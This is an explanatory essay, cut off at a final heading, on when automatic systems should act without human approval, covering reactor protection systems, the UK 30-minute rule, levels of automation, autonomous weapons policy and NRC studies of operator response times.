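# Human supervision and automatic intervention, from nuclear plants to autonomous weapons

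## The argument that machines must act when people are too slow

Most dangerous machinery has a person in charge, and some also has an automatic system that acts without that person's approval. Such systems shut down nuclear reactors and, on some warships, fire at incoming missiles. Engineers and armed forces defend both practices with nearly the same reasoning, which we can call the speed argument. They say the danger develops faster than anyone can understand it and respond correctly, so people have to let the machine respond alone.

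Suppose the pumps that push cooling water through a reactor core lose power. The flow drops, the fuel begins to heat up, and instruments detect the change almost at once. When enough of them show a reading past a preset limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Engineers call this a trip. The operators learn of it from the alarms. A common design rule is that safety must not depend on any action from them for the first thirty minutes. The plant must then be brought to a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing harm. For a reactor, that means shut down and cooled.

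A warship's crew can set a gun with its own radar to fire automatically at a missile skimming over the sea towards the ship. The radar finds the missile, a computer checks its speed and heading against stored criteria, and the gun fires. Larger systems let the crew choose how much to automate. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes three modes for the US Navy's Aegis system, which connects a ship's sensors to its weapons. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the shot, but an operator must press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without any operator action, because an operator might not finish the necessary steps in time.

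In both cases people decided in advance, by setting the limit on coolant flow or switching the gun to automatic. The machine then started the protective action without human approval, which engineers call automatic initiation. Unlike a reactor trip, which shuts down the reactor, the gun destroys its target.

### Supervisors and loops

The reactor operator and the sailor are both supervisors. In supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and occasionally intervenes. Much of the vocabulary comes from the problem of controlling robot arms on the sea floor, the subject of Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Guiding every movement of such an arm by hand is difficult because signals can take time to reach it and the water is often murky. It helps to have a computer make the fast corrections at the arm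 while the person sends instructions. With one experimental system of the period, an operator could record the motions for unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box, then start the whole sequence with one button and halt it with another.

So a mild form of the speed argument was there from the beginning. If the operator pressed stop, the arm stayed where it was and people had as long as they wanted to think. There is no such pause with an overheating core or a missile. In such emergencies the supervisor may not choose when control passes between person and machine. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, note that emergency braking in cars can switch itself on and override the driver.

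People usually describe the supervisor's position in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and the person at most hears about it afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation (a person who prevents unintended harm), autonomous weapons (a person who authorises an action) and machine learning (a person whose feedback trains the system). These are fairly different jobs, and the phrase has been ambiguous ever since.

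*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the distinction more cleanly, by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can divert it. On this account, a person whose signature is compulsory is still in the loop, however routine signing has become, while a supervisor who watches closely but has no power to stop anything is not on the loop.

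The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A ship's gun in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even if a sailor is ready to switch it off. However, Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

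### From approval to veto

Sheridan and Verplank also devised a finer scale, the ten levels of automation. Inagaki gives a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The levels look like this, together with what follows at each one if the person does nothing:

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
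| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The machine acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The machine acts |
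| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The machine acts |

The choice of ten levels is not very important, and a version in Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, has nine. A reactor trip belongs at level 7, and the Aegis mode with the fire button belongs at level 5.

The most important step here is from level 5 to level 6. Inagaki places the boundary of human authority there. Up to level 5 the person has the final say, but from level 6 the person may not. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this step as one more increment, even though the person's role changes in kind, from approving actions to being able to stop them.

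A person who is confused, busy or asleep blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6, with the same result as if they had studied the situation and agreed. At level 6 somebody also has to find a good enough reason to stop before the time limit, whereas at level 5 they had to find a good enough reason to act.

How much authority a person keeps at level 6 depends almost entirely on the length of the veto window, which the scale doesn't specify. Ten minutes might be enough to investigate. Half a second is not, so a system with that window is effectively at level 7, even though it has a veto button. Baum and Laux likewise conclude that the driver isn't meaningfully on the loop during emergency braking, because the car brakes too fast for real-time correction. A person may still be able to adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory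 control. The term also fits what a reactor engineer does when choosing a trip limit.

Dropping the approval step can save time even in slow procedures. Inagaki reports a computer simulation, by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, of one part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, in which the operator or the automation must shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about the reliability of the operators and the automation. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, the only one of the three that requires human approval, was best on neither measure. The operators were simulated, so the result is suggestive at best, but it shows why designers are drawn to level 6.

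### Speed for machines, judgement for people

The idea that machines are better at acting quickly is older than the scale. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint them in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, machines are better at responding quickly to control signals, applying force smoothly, repetitive work, deduction and doing many things at once, while people are better at improvising, seeing patterns, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement.

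In 2014 Sheridan called Fitts's list well out of date, since sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the tasks Fitts gave to people. His earlier and more basic objection, which Inagaki quotes, was that applying the list to a real task requires data on performance in that context, and mostly no such data exist. Sheridan wanted to stop treating humans and machines as competitors but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two complement each other. Fitts came to a similar view, and in 1962 described the effort to compare them as "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough approximation that captures the main regularity, which is that designers automate what machines do better.

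The list has a more specific defect when applied to the speed argument. Deciding whether to shoot at a radar track takes both a fast response and judgement within the same short interval. The list assigns the fast response to the machine and the judgement to the person, but gives no guidance for when there isn't time to go from one to the other. The report also urged "great caution" about expecting people to monitor complex automatic machines successfully and take over after a breakdown.

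### Four conditions

People tend to state the speed argument in a single sentence. Revised US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg News describes in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, has a typical one, that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A lot is missing between "people are slow" and "the machine should act without approval". Reconstructed as an inference (this is an analysis, and no regulator's official test), the argument needs four conditions:

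1. The time available is shorter than a person needs to act reliably.
2. The machine can recognise the danger reliably.
3. Acting wrongly costs much less than failing to act.
4. The deadline comes from the process, and nobody can lengthen it.

If all four conditions hold, then waiting for approval means accepting the harm, and the machine should have the authority to start the action. If any of them fails, this conclusion doesn't follow. There might still be another reason to give the machine that authority, such as that it makes fewer mistakes than people do even with an hour to think, but that is an argument about accuracy and needs its own evidence.

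The time available runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment at which action still prevents harm. The time required is how long a person needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide and act. If a person can reliably do all of this in the time available, a designer can require human approval and lose nothing that matters. Anyone can press a button within a second, but working out whether it is the right button takes longer, and a person who skips that step adds nothing to the machine's decision.

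The time people need to act can also depend on how much of the task is automated. Supervisors who have to take over from failed automation can be slower or less accurate than people who were already doing the task by hand, according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation brought better routine performance and a lower workload, but also a weaker grasp of the situation and worse takeovers. A designer who automates a task may therefore make an operator who was once fast enough too slow, and can then cite that slowness as a reason to automate further.

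Danger is easier to recognize in a reactor than on a radar screen. In a reactor, the dangerous condition is a measurable quantity crossing a limit, and the engineers know how the plant behaves. A radar supplies speed, height and heading, from which a person or machine must infer that an object is a hostile missile. A machine that makes this inference badly will only make the mistake sooner than a person would. Engineers call a protective action taken without real danger a spurious actuation, and every automatic system sensitive enough to be useful will produce some.

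Whether that is tolerable depends on the costs, and here a little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of failing to act when it is, and *F* the cost of acting when it isn't. Assume that the action works and that a correct action costs nothing extra. Then acting beats holding back when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

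If a missed danger is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the machine should act when the chance of danger is above about 1 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if the two are equally bad, and to about 91 percent if the false alarm is ten times worse. A needless reactor trip interrupts electricity generation and causes some wear on the equipment, so a protection system that trips readily is acceptable. A needless shot may kill people, and there is no safe state to return to afterwards. Unless a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, a shortage of time shows only that nobody can check the decision, and that supports holding fire as much as firing.

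The condition about deadlines is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to assume a deadline is fixed. Sometimes it is, as when the pumps have stopped and nobody can make the fuel heat up more slowly. The deadline is less clear in an example from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software. The paper argues that when an automated system can patch a flaw in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck and organisations will remove it. They may, but unless an attacker is about to use that particular flaw, the speed of the patch has no bearing on how soon the harm arrives, and a ten-minute approval would only delay the patch by ten minutes. Where people can lengthen a deadline, by design or by choosing to go slower, giving the machine authority becomes one option to weigh against others.

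Sheridan is sympathetic to the argument within these limits. He writes that if a person must act within a well-defined window, automation should take control, at least to buy time for the person to recover. He then asks whether anyone can define such situations well, and how long the automation should wait before taking control.

Under American policy, urgency alone does not exempt an autonomous weapon from senior review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", but only if an operator supervises them, they target objects and not people, and they are used for local defence of a crewed platform or a staffed installation. An autonomous weapon that attacked people would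 need the full review, however little time it had to act.

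## How a nuclear plant protects itself before operators act

Nuclear regulators apply the speed argument through the thirty-minute design rule. They also expect plants to prevent operators from switching off safety equipment that is working correctly.

The reactor protection system triggers the plant's automatic safety actions. Engineers keep it separate from the controls used for day-to-day running, and it acts only when something goes wrong. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes a picture of a tightrope walker above a net. A plant could run normally without its safety systems, just as the walker could cross without the net.

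### From the sensor to the pumps

Suppose a pipe breaks in the cooling circuit of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type. The water in the circuit is normally at about 155 bar, or 155 times atmospheric pressure, and as it escapes the pressure falls. Four separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure the pressure and compare it with a setpoint, the preset value at which a channel calls for a trip. When two of the four call for one, circuit breakers open and the control rods drop. (In a boiling water reactor the rods enter from below, so stored pressure has to drive them upwards.)

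The rods stop the chain reaction, but the fuel goes on producing heat because the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep decaying. Just after the trip, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the reactor's previous power. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces 210 megawatts at first and roughly 50 megawatts half an hour later, which is easily enough to melt the fuel if nothing removes the heat. So another automatic signal, typically triggered at a lower pressure setpoint, starts the emergency cooling pumps and opens their valves. If the plant has lost its connection to the grid, diesel generators start and power the pumps.

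Typical times for a pressurised water reactor look like this, though they vary with the design:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Sensors respond, channels vote and breakers open | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Rods fall into the core | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Diesel generators start, if the grid has failed | About 10 seconds |
| Emergency pumps deliver water to the cooling circuit | 30 to 40 seconds after the signal to start cooling |

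The pressure may cross the setpoint a second after a large pipe breaks, or minutes after a small one starts to leak. The shutdown then takes about five seconds, which is too short for anyone in the control room to diagnose a broken pipe.

Control rods can stick. A civil reactor should have at least two different and independent ways of shutting down, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the regulator's main principles. The alternative to the rods is often an injection of boron, which absorbs neutrons.

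Because the rods fall when the current stops, a power failure has the same effect as a trip signal. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its failures leave the plant safe, and they try to make the rest of the system fail-safe too. For example, a sensor can send a small current even when its reading is zero, so that a broken wire produces an impossible reading and the channel signals for a trip. But a failure is safe only with respect to a particular danger. ONR gives the example of a seat belt buckle that stays shut when it breaks, which protects the passenger in a collision but traps them if the car then catches fire. ONR also concedes that making every failure safe is very difficult, and settles for covering the most likely ones and the loss of power or other supplies. Its greatest concern is a failure that blocks the safety function without any sign, because only regular testing will find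 it.

### Choosing a setpoint

Engineers choose a setpoint by working backwards from the damage they want to prevent. Suppose their analysis shows that the breakers must open before the pressure drops below 125 bar. If the pressure is falling by 1 bar per second and the system takes two seconds to respond, the engineers add 2 bar for the delay. If the instruments can read as much as 3 bar too high, they add another 3 bar for the error. The setpoint is then 130 bar, which is 25 bar below the normal pressure and leaves room for ordinary fluctuations. With a setpoint of 145 bar, the reactor would trip sooner in an accident, but it would also trip during many disturbances that the ordinary controls could have handled.

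Designers also have to choose what to measure, and ONR wants sensors to measure the dangerous condition as directly as possible. To detect a loss of coolant flow, a designer may measure the drop in pressure across a plate with a hole in it, because that drop depends reliably on the flow. Measuring the pump's speed or power draw would need a special justification, because a pump can keep spinning while the pipe beyond it is blocked. For the most important functions, ONR's draft also calls for diversity in how the system detects a fault, preferably by using different variables. A broken pipe lowers the pressure in the cooling circuit and raises it in the surrounding building, so a system that measures both can still detect the break despite a mistake about either one.

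### How voting trades missed trips against spurious ones

Channels make two kinds of error. A channel may fail to call for a trip when the plant needs one, or it may call for one when nothing is wrong. To see what voting does about this, suppose that each error has a probability of 1 in 100 and that the channels fail independently. (Real channels should do better than this, but round numbers make the pattern clearer.)

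| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |

Three or more channels let designers reduce both missed trips and spurious trips, whereas two only let them trade one error for the other. If each channel fails with probability *q*, a two-of-four system misses a trip with a probability of about 4*q*³, because at least three channels must fail together. If each channel raises a false alarm with probability *s*, the system trips spuriously with a probability of about 6*s*², because at least two must do so at once.

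The fourth channel is also useful during maintenance. Technicians testing a channel may need to hold it in its "no trip" state, which British engineers call a veto (unrelated to a supervisor's veto over a single action). With one channel vetoed, a two-of-three system needs both remaining channels to agree, and its chance of missing a trip rises from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 50. ONR therefore rules out any veto that leaves a system needing all of its remaining channels to agree. A two-of-four system with one channel vetoed becomes a two-of-three system, which is still reliable.

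The figures in the table assume that the four channels fail independently. Suppose instead that one channel failure in twenty comes from a shared cause, such as a design error or a bad calibration procedure, and disables all four. They would then fail together about once in 2,000 demands, regardless of how many votes a trip requires. A missed trip is much worse than a spurious one, which is a reason to let any one channel trip the reactor. But moving from two-of-four to one-of-four would barely change the chance of a missed trip, while raising the chance of a spurious one from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 25.

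ONR limits reliability claims for this reason. For a system without diversity, it normally accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands, or one in 100,000 in exceptional cases, so it would not accept the table's figure of one in 250,000. It is much stricter about complex technology. Without a robust justification, a plant should not depend on a complex safety system to fail less often than about three times in ten demands. ONR set this limit because nobody knows how reliable a particular complex system is, and the one protecting against the fault in question may be much worse than most, not because it thinks such systems typically fail that often. The less certain a system's reliability is, the less the plant should depend on it.

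Spurious trips create safety risks as well as interrupting electricity production. ONR notes that frequent trips mean more restarts, which are a more dangerous mode of operation, and that they put operators under pressure to restart the plant before anyone has properly fixed the fault. They also weaken confidence that a safety action is responding to a real problem.

### The 30-minute rule

The case for automating a five-second shutdown is obvious, but it is less so for actions that a person could in principle carry out within ten or twenty minutes, such as starting an extra pump. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (November 2024) recommends that safety systems start automatically and work without human intervention for fast-acting faults, typically those needing a response in less than 30 minutes. In keeping with international practice for power reactors, no human action should be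 necessary for approximately 30 minutes.

The rule affects the size of equipment as well as how it starts. If emergency pumps draw 200 litres a second and an operator has to switch them to a new supply when the tank is empty, the tank must hold at least 360 cubic metres to last half an hour. A smaller tank would break the rule even if the pumps started automatically.

The rule is guidance for inspectors, and a licensee (the company that holds the site licence) can depart from it if it gives good reasons. The rule covers only design basis faults, those that a plant must be designed to withstand. In probabilistic studies of risk, analysts instead use their best estimate of how long people will take to act. The rule doesn't apply to severe accidents either, but ONR advises considerable caution about any claim that operators will act early in one. They will have met such conditions only in exercises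 and perhaps a few simulator sessions.

International guidance gives a similar figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* says the minimum time before operators act "may be" 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant. It offers these times as examples and leaves analysts to justify the time for their own reactor. ONR quotes this passage but describes the 30 minutes as a required minimum.

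The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also says that operators should not need to start a safety system within 30 minutes of the initiating event (*Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors 2020*, 2021, as quoted by ONR). If a design requires earlier action, this must be justified and supported by clear written procedures that staff regularly practise in a full-scope simulator.

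WENRA counts the half-hour from the fault, whereas ONR counts it from when the operators receive an indication that the plant needs protection. Often the two moments are nearly the same. But if a slow leak goes unnoticed for 20 minutes, the operators have 10 minutes after the first alarm under WENRA's rule and the full 30 under ONR's, which means the British plant must stay safe without operator action for 50 minutes. WENRA separately requires that control room staff get enough time to understand the situation, so a designer couldn't simply assume that 10 minutes is enough.

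This difference may soon disappear. The ONR draft counts the 30 minutes "from the fault, unless appropriately justified", essentially as WENRA does. The consultation document, ONR (2026), explains the main changes but doesn't mention this one, so the change may just be a by-product of shortening the text. It gives December 2026 as the target date for publishing the final version.

### The timeline, with an example

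ONR uses a timeline of the fault to check whether a manual action is acceptable. The plant first needs the safety system at T0, and the operators are alerted at T1. From T2, analysts may credit a manual action, which means assuming in the safety case (the written argument that the plant is safe) that somebody carries it out. T3 is the latest the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition, which the plant reaches at T4.

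Tp is the analysts' cautious estimate of when the operators will have detected the problem, diagnosed it and planned a response. Tc is when they finish carrying it out. T2 is 30 minutes after T1, or at Tp if that is later. The design passes if Tc comes before T3.

Suppose the alert arrives one minute after the fault and the manual action takes six minutes. The table compares two deadlines, assuming the crew is ready to act within the half-hour.

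| Point on the timeline | Deadline at minute 45 | Deadline at minute 25 |
|---|---|---|
| T0: the plant needs the safety system | 0 | 0 |
| T1: operators receive the alert | 1 | 1 |
| T2: analysts may credit manual action | 31 | 31 |
| Tc: operators finish the action | 37 | 37 |
| T3: last moment for the safety system to start | 45 | 25 |
| Result | Passes with 8 minutes to spare | Fails by 12 minutes |

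The designer may leave the action to the operators if the later deadline applies, but has to automate it or change the plant to make the deadline later if the earlier one does.

The result at minute 25 doesn't depend on how good the operators are. Even if a crew diagnosed the fault in five minutes and finished by minute 12, well before the deadline, the analysts still couldn't credit the action. But a slow diagnosis does count against the design. A crew that needed until minute 41 to diagnose the fault would finish at minute 47 and miss even the later deadline. ONR also recommends checking whether a small delay would push a design over a cliff edge. In the first case, the crew can lose almost eight minutes before that happens.

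Actions out in the plant take longer than those in the control room. ONR expects at least 30 minutes to be allowed for diagnosis in the control room, plus time for communication, travel and the task itself. If it takes three minutes to brief a colleague, ten for the colleague to reach a valve and six to turn it, the action finishes after 49 minutes, which is too late. ONR accepts 60 minutes as an early design assumption for such work, though not as a rule, and warns that it may not be enough.

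### Where the 30 minutes come from

In an appendix, ONR admits that the 30-minute period does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Any such estimate would depend on the event, the plant and how well the plant supports its staff. The period exists to make designers provide big enough automatic systems, so that an operator's mistake does less harm.

The 30-minute criterion rests on the premise that the likelihood of error "is highest immediately after the onset of an event". Operators may be under stress and facing many alarms before they fully understand the situation. The risk then falls as they get time to think. This is plausible, but ONR gives no error rates to support it, and the premise is no reason to choose 30 minutes over 20 or 40. Specialists in the United States have disputed the use of such a time criterion. ONR also tells its inspectors that available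 time is never the only influence on how well operators perform and may not be the main one. Clear procedures and good displays might matter more than another ten minutes.

The rule supports only the claim that a plant's safety shouldn't depend on its operators during the period when they are most likely to make mistakes. It isn't evidence that people need half an hour to respond to an emergency. The case for the rule is partly about reliability. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2014), which is now in force, asks designers to minimise dependence on human action in keeping a plant safe. That principle doesn't mention speed, and ONR regards automatic initiation as normally more reliable than a person. British regulators would prefer automatic protection even for many slow faults.

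### Operators may start a safety action but not cancel one

Operators may still act during the half-hour. ONR wants them to be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically, since they may notice the need first. If a safety system doesn't work properly, they may repair it or find another way to bring the plant to a safe state. They may even act for commercial reasons, as long as this can't undo the work of a correctly functioning safety system.

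Operators should not be able to disable or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. In the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically and that the core needed. ONR expects a safety system to keep running after the reading returns to normal, until somebody resets it by hand under controlled procedures.

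Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't capture this arrangement, because they give the person a single degree of authority over an action, while operators here have full authority to start a trip and almost none to stop one. The operators and the protection system form an "either of two" voting arrangement, so a needed trip fails to happen only if both miss the danger, but either can cause a spurious one. This suits a reactor, where a spurious trip does relatively little harm, but it would suit a weapon badly, because either the person or the machine could fire by mistake and the other could not prevent it.

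In practice, a safety action counts as "correct" if the system is responding properly to a current signal, even if that signal is wrong. If several sensors are misleading in the same way, operators may be unable to stop pumps that the plant doesn't need, and pumping cold water into an intact cooling circuit can overfill it. ONR acknowledges that safety systems can create new hazards by operating at the wrong time. How well the ban on cancelling protects the plant therefore depends on the setpoints, the voting and the choice of variables that produce the signal.

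ONR would never allow a manual override, which blocks an automatic action, on the systems that shut a reactor down and keep it shut down. For systems that maintain cooling or prevent a release of radioactive material, it would allow one only if there is demonstrably no other way to avoid more severe consequences. It calls overrides potentially very dangerous because their safety normally depends on the operator having understood the situation correctly.

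### Who may act sooner

Some older plants don't comply with the 30-minute rule. ONR judges them case by case, and the licensee has to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable. The alarm must be unambiguous and hard to miss, the action must be simple, and the operators need feedback on whether it worked. They also need regular training that emphasizes the decision itself, because the action will be rare and may be commercially costly. Operators may hesitate to shut down a plant if they suspect the shutdown will prove unnecessary.

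Licensees of facilities other than power reactors can argue that the 30-minute period has little value there, because the equipment may be simpler and the possible faults fewer. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, protecting the workers may only require evacuating them. The evacuation should not be delayed for 30 minutes, but the licensee still has to show by analysis how long it takes.

ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might be credited with reacting to an alarm or keeping control of a load in well under 30 minutes. The driver is already operating the crane, only a few things can go wrong, they are obvious when they do, and the right response is always to stop. A reactor operator has to work out which of many possible faults has occurred before knowing what to do.

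## How often operators and automatic systems fail

British regulators favour automatic protection partly because they expect it to be more reliable than a person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once tried to quantify that expectation. In 1978 it opened B-17, a "generic issue" (a safety question common to many plants), to decide which safety actions plants should automate and how much time operators need for the others. At the time, some plants relied on operators to respond to certain faults. At some pressurised water reactors, operators also had to perform the "switchover" by hand. When the emergency water tank ran low, they realigned the pumps to recirculate water that had already passed through the broken cooling circuit.

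### The 1982 estimate

According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency's staff estimated in March 1982 how much risk more automation would remove. They assumed that an automatic control fails about once in 10,000 demands, and that a trained operator fails about once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On these assumptions, replacing the operator with an automatic control would prevent 99 percent of the early failures and 90 percent of the later ones.

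The staff measured risk in man-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. They put the total for American plants over their remaining lives at 280,000 man-rem, blamed operator error for 40 percent of it, and divided that share equally between the early and later periods. The NRC published the assumptions and the results without the arithmetic in between, but these steps reproduce its figures:

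| Step | Early period (man-rem) | Later period (man-rem) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from operator error | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Multiply by the share of actions that operators take | × 10% = 5,600 | × 50% = 28,000 |
| Multiply by the share of those actions to be automated | × 50% = 2,800 | × 20% = 5,600 |
| Multiply by the share of failures that automation prevents | × 99% = about 2,800 | × 90% = about 5,000 |

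The changes would avoid a total of 7,800 man-rem, or roughly 50 for each of 143 plants. The staff translated this into one core melt avoided in about 2.6 million years of reactor operation. They expected the changes to cost $72 million, or about $9,200 for each man-rem avoided, and gave the issue medium priority.

The second row of the table looks like a mistake. The 56,000 man-rem is already the risk from operators' errors, so there seems to be no reason to reduce it again to account for machines taking most of the actions. Without that row, automation saves about 28,000 man-rem in the early period and 10,000 in the later one, for a total nearly five times the published one. The early period then has the larger saving, as the speed argument would suggest, whereas in the published figures the later period does.

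Even the corrected figure would be very rough. The failure rates were round-number assumptions, and nobody had measured them for this purpose. The NRC acknowledged that a detailed analysis of particular designs could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The staff also included no cost for automatic systems that act when they shouldn't. The estimate isn't evidence that machines are a hundred times more reliable than operators in an emergency, because the staff assumed this at the start.

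### What 24 groups of operators did in a simulator

To get real data, the NRC paid for experiments in training simulators. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, recorded 24 groups of operators from three utilities as they dealt with ten faults at a simulated boiling water reactor. The operators were on refresher courses and didn't know which fault was coming. Most groups had four members, more than the two or three people who usually ran a single reactor. A computer logged every switch they touched. The response time ran from the first sign of the fault, usually an alarm, to the first significant action by anyone in the group.

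The researchers wanted to test a draft industry standard on how much time a designer must allow before relying on an operator. The draft sorted faults into categories by severity and rarity, and allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes before the first action, plus at least 45 seconds for each control the operator had to move. A fault in the most severe category that called for four such movements would need at least 23 minutes, and if the action was needed sooner, the designer had to automate it.

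Six of the ten faults show the pattern:

| Fault | Severity category | Median response | Time by which 95% of groups would respond | Time allowed by the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged fuel | Highest | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Loss of outside power | Middle | 12 seconds | 55 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Relief valve stuck open | Middle | 89 seconds | 350 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Turbine trip | Lowest | 17 seconds | 54 seconds | 5 minutes |
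| Leaking condenser tube | Lowest | 75 seconds | 322 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Lowest | 185 seconds | 387 seconds | 5 minutes |

Operators responded fastest to the fault for which the draft allowed the most time. Some groups took longer than the five minutes allowed for one of the mildest faults, the loss of condenser vacuum. The clarity of the signal and the simplicity of the response seem to explain the response times better. Damaged fuel sets off an unmistakable alarm, and operators know the first steps by heart. When a relief valve stuck open, someone had to walk to a recorder on a back panel to find out which one. The loss of vacuum first appeared as a slow decline in the generator's output, which is easy to miss.

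Beare and colleagues found no systematic link between a fault's severity and response time, and only a weak one between a group's experience and how fast it responded. This is limited evidence about severe accidents, because only one of the ten faults was in the highest severity category. Nobody in a simulator is in danger either, and real fear might well slow people down.

The operators also left out 33 of the 614 control movements that their procedures specifically required, or 5.4 percent. That is about five times the rate in the NRC's estimate for the early period, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the omissions were minor housekeeping, and forgetting one step that involved four switches counted as four errors. The rate ranged from zero to about 10 percent across utilities. Operators from the plant that the simulator copied missed 3 percent.

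Speed and accuracy had no simple relationship. Five of the six fastest groups made no recorded omissions, yet the faults that operators responded to fastest tended to have the most omissions. Perhaps operators handled those faults from memory and consulted the written procedures for the others, though the researchers had no record of when anyone opened the procedures. They concluded that enough time is necessary for reliable action but doesn't guarantee it.

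### Time-reliability curves

Analysts often present such data as a time-reliability curve, which shows the probability that nobody has taken the right action by a given time. When a feedwater pump failed in the simulator, this probability was 50 percent after 10 seconds, 25 percent after 20, 10 percent after 35 and 5 percent after 54. The curve falls steeply at first and then slowly, because a few groups take several times longer than the rest.

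Designers care mostly about rare failures, but twenty-four groups are too few to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 10,000. Any estimated probability much below 5 percent therefore depends on the curve the analyst chose.

One well-known curve comes from the human cognitive reliability model, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic developed in 1984 from simulator data. For a well-practised response, the probability that the crew fails to act in time is

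*P* = exp{−[(*t*/*m* − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2},

where *t* is the time available and *m* is the median time crews take. A standard example concerns a reactor that should have tripped automatically but didn't, so that operators have 79 seconds to trip it by hand. The median time is 25 seconds, which the analyst raises to 32 to allow for stress. Keeping that median and varying the time available gives these results:

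| Time available | Probability that the crew is too slow |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 14 in 100 |
| 60 seconds | 3 in 100 |
| 79 seconds | 3 in 1,000 |
| 120 seconds | 1 in 74,000 |

The last figure isn't believable as an overall failure rate. It implies that 41 extra seconds would make the crew more reliable than the NRC's staff assumed an automatic control to be. The formula covers only crews that respond too slowly, not those that misunderstand the fault or deliberately break a rule. Extra time may not help a crew that is confident in the wrong diagnosis. A realistic curve should flatten out at a failure rate set by these other errors, and simulator response times alone can't show what that rate is.

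In *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the last report of the same research programme, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues proposed a computer model that deals with part of this problem. Its simulated operators can skip steps, do them wrongly and recover from errors. The model produces a distribution of times to finish the task correctly, which a designer can compare with the deadline.

Plants did not always allow for such errors. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the approved switchover involved more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company adopted a new procedure, which assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes for the switchover after a small pipe break. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) criticises the company for lacking good evidence that operators could manage the hardest case, in which a particular valve fails to close by itself. Its simulator couldn't reproduce that failure,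 and its analysis ignored mistakes that operators might plausibly make and have to correct.

### Why the NRC set no time rule

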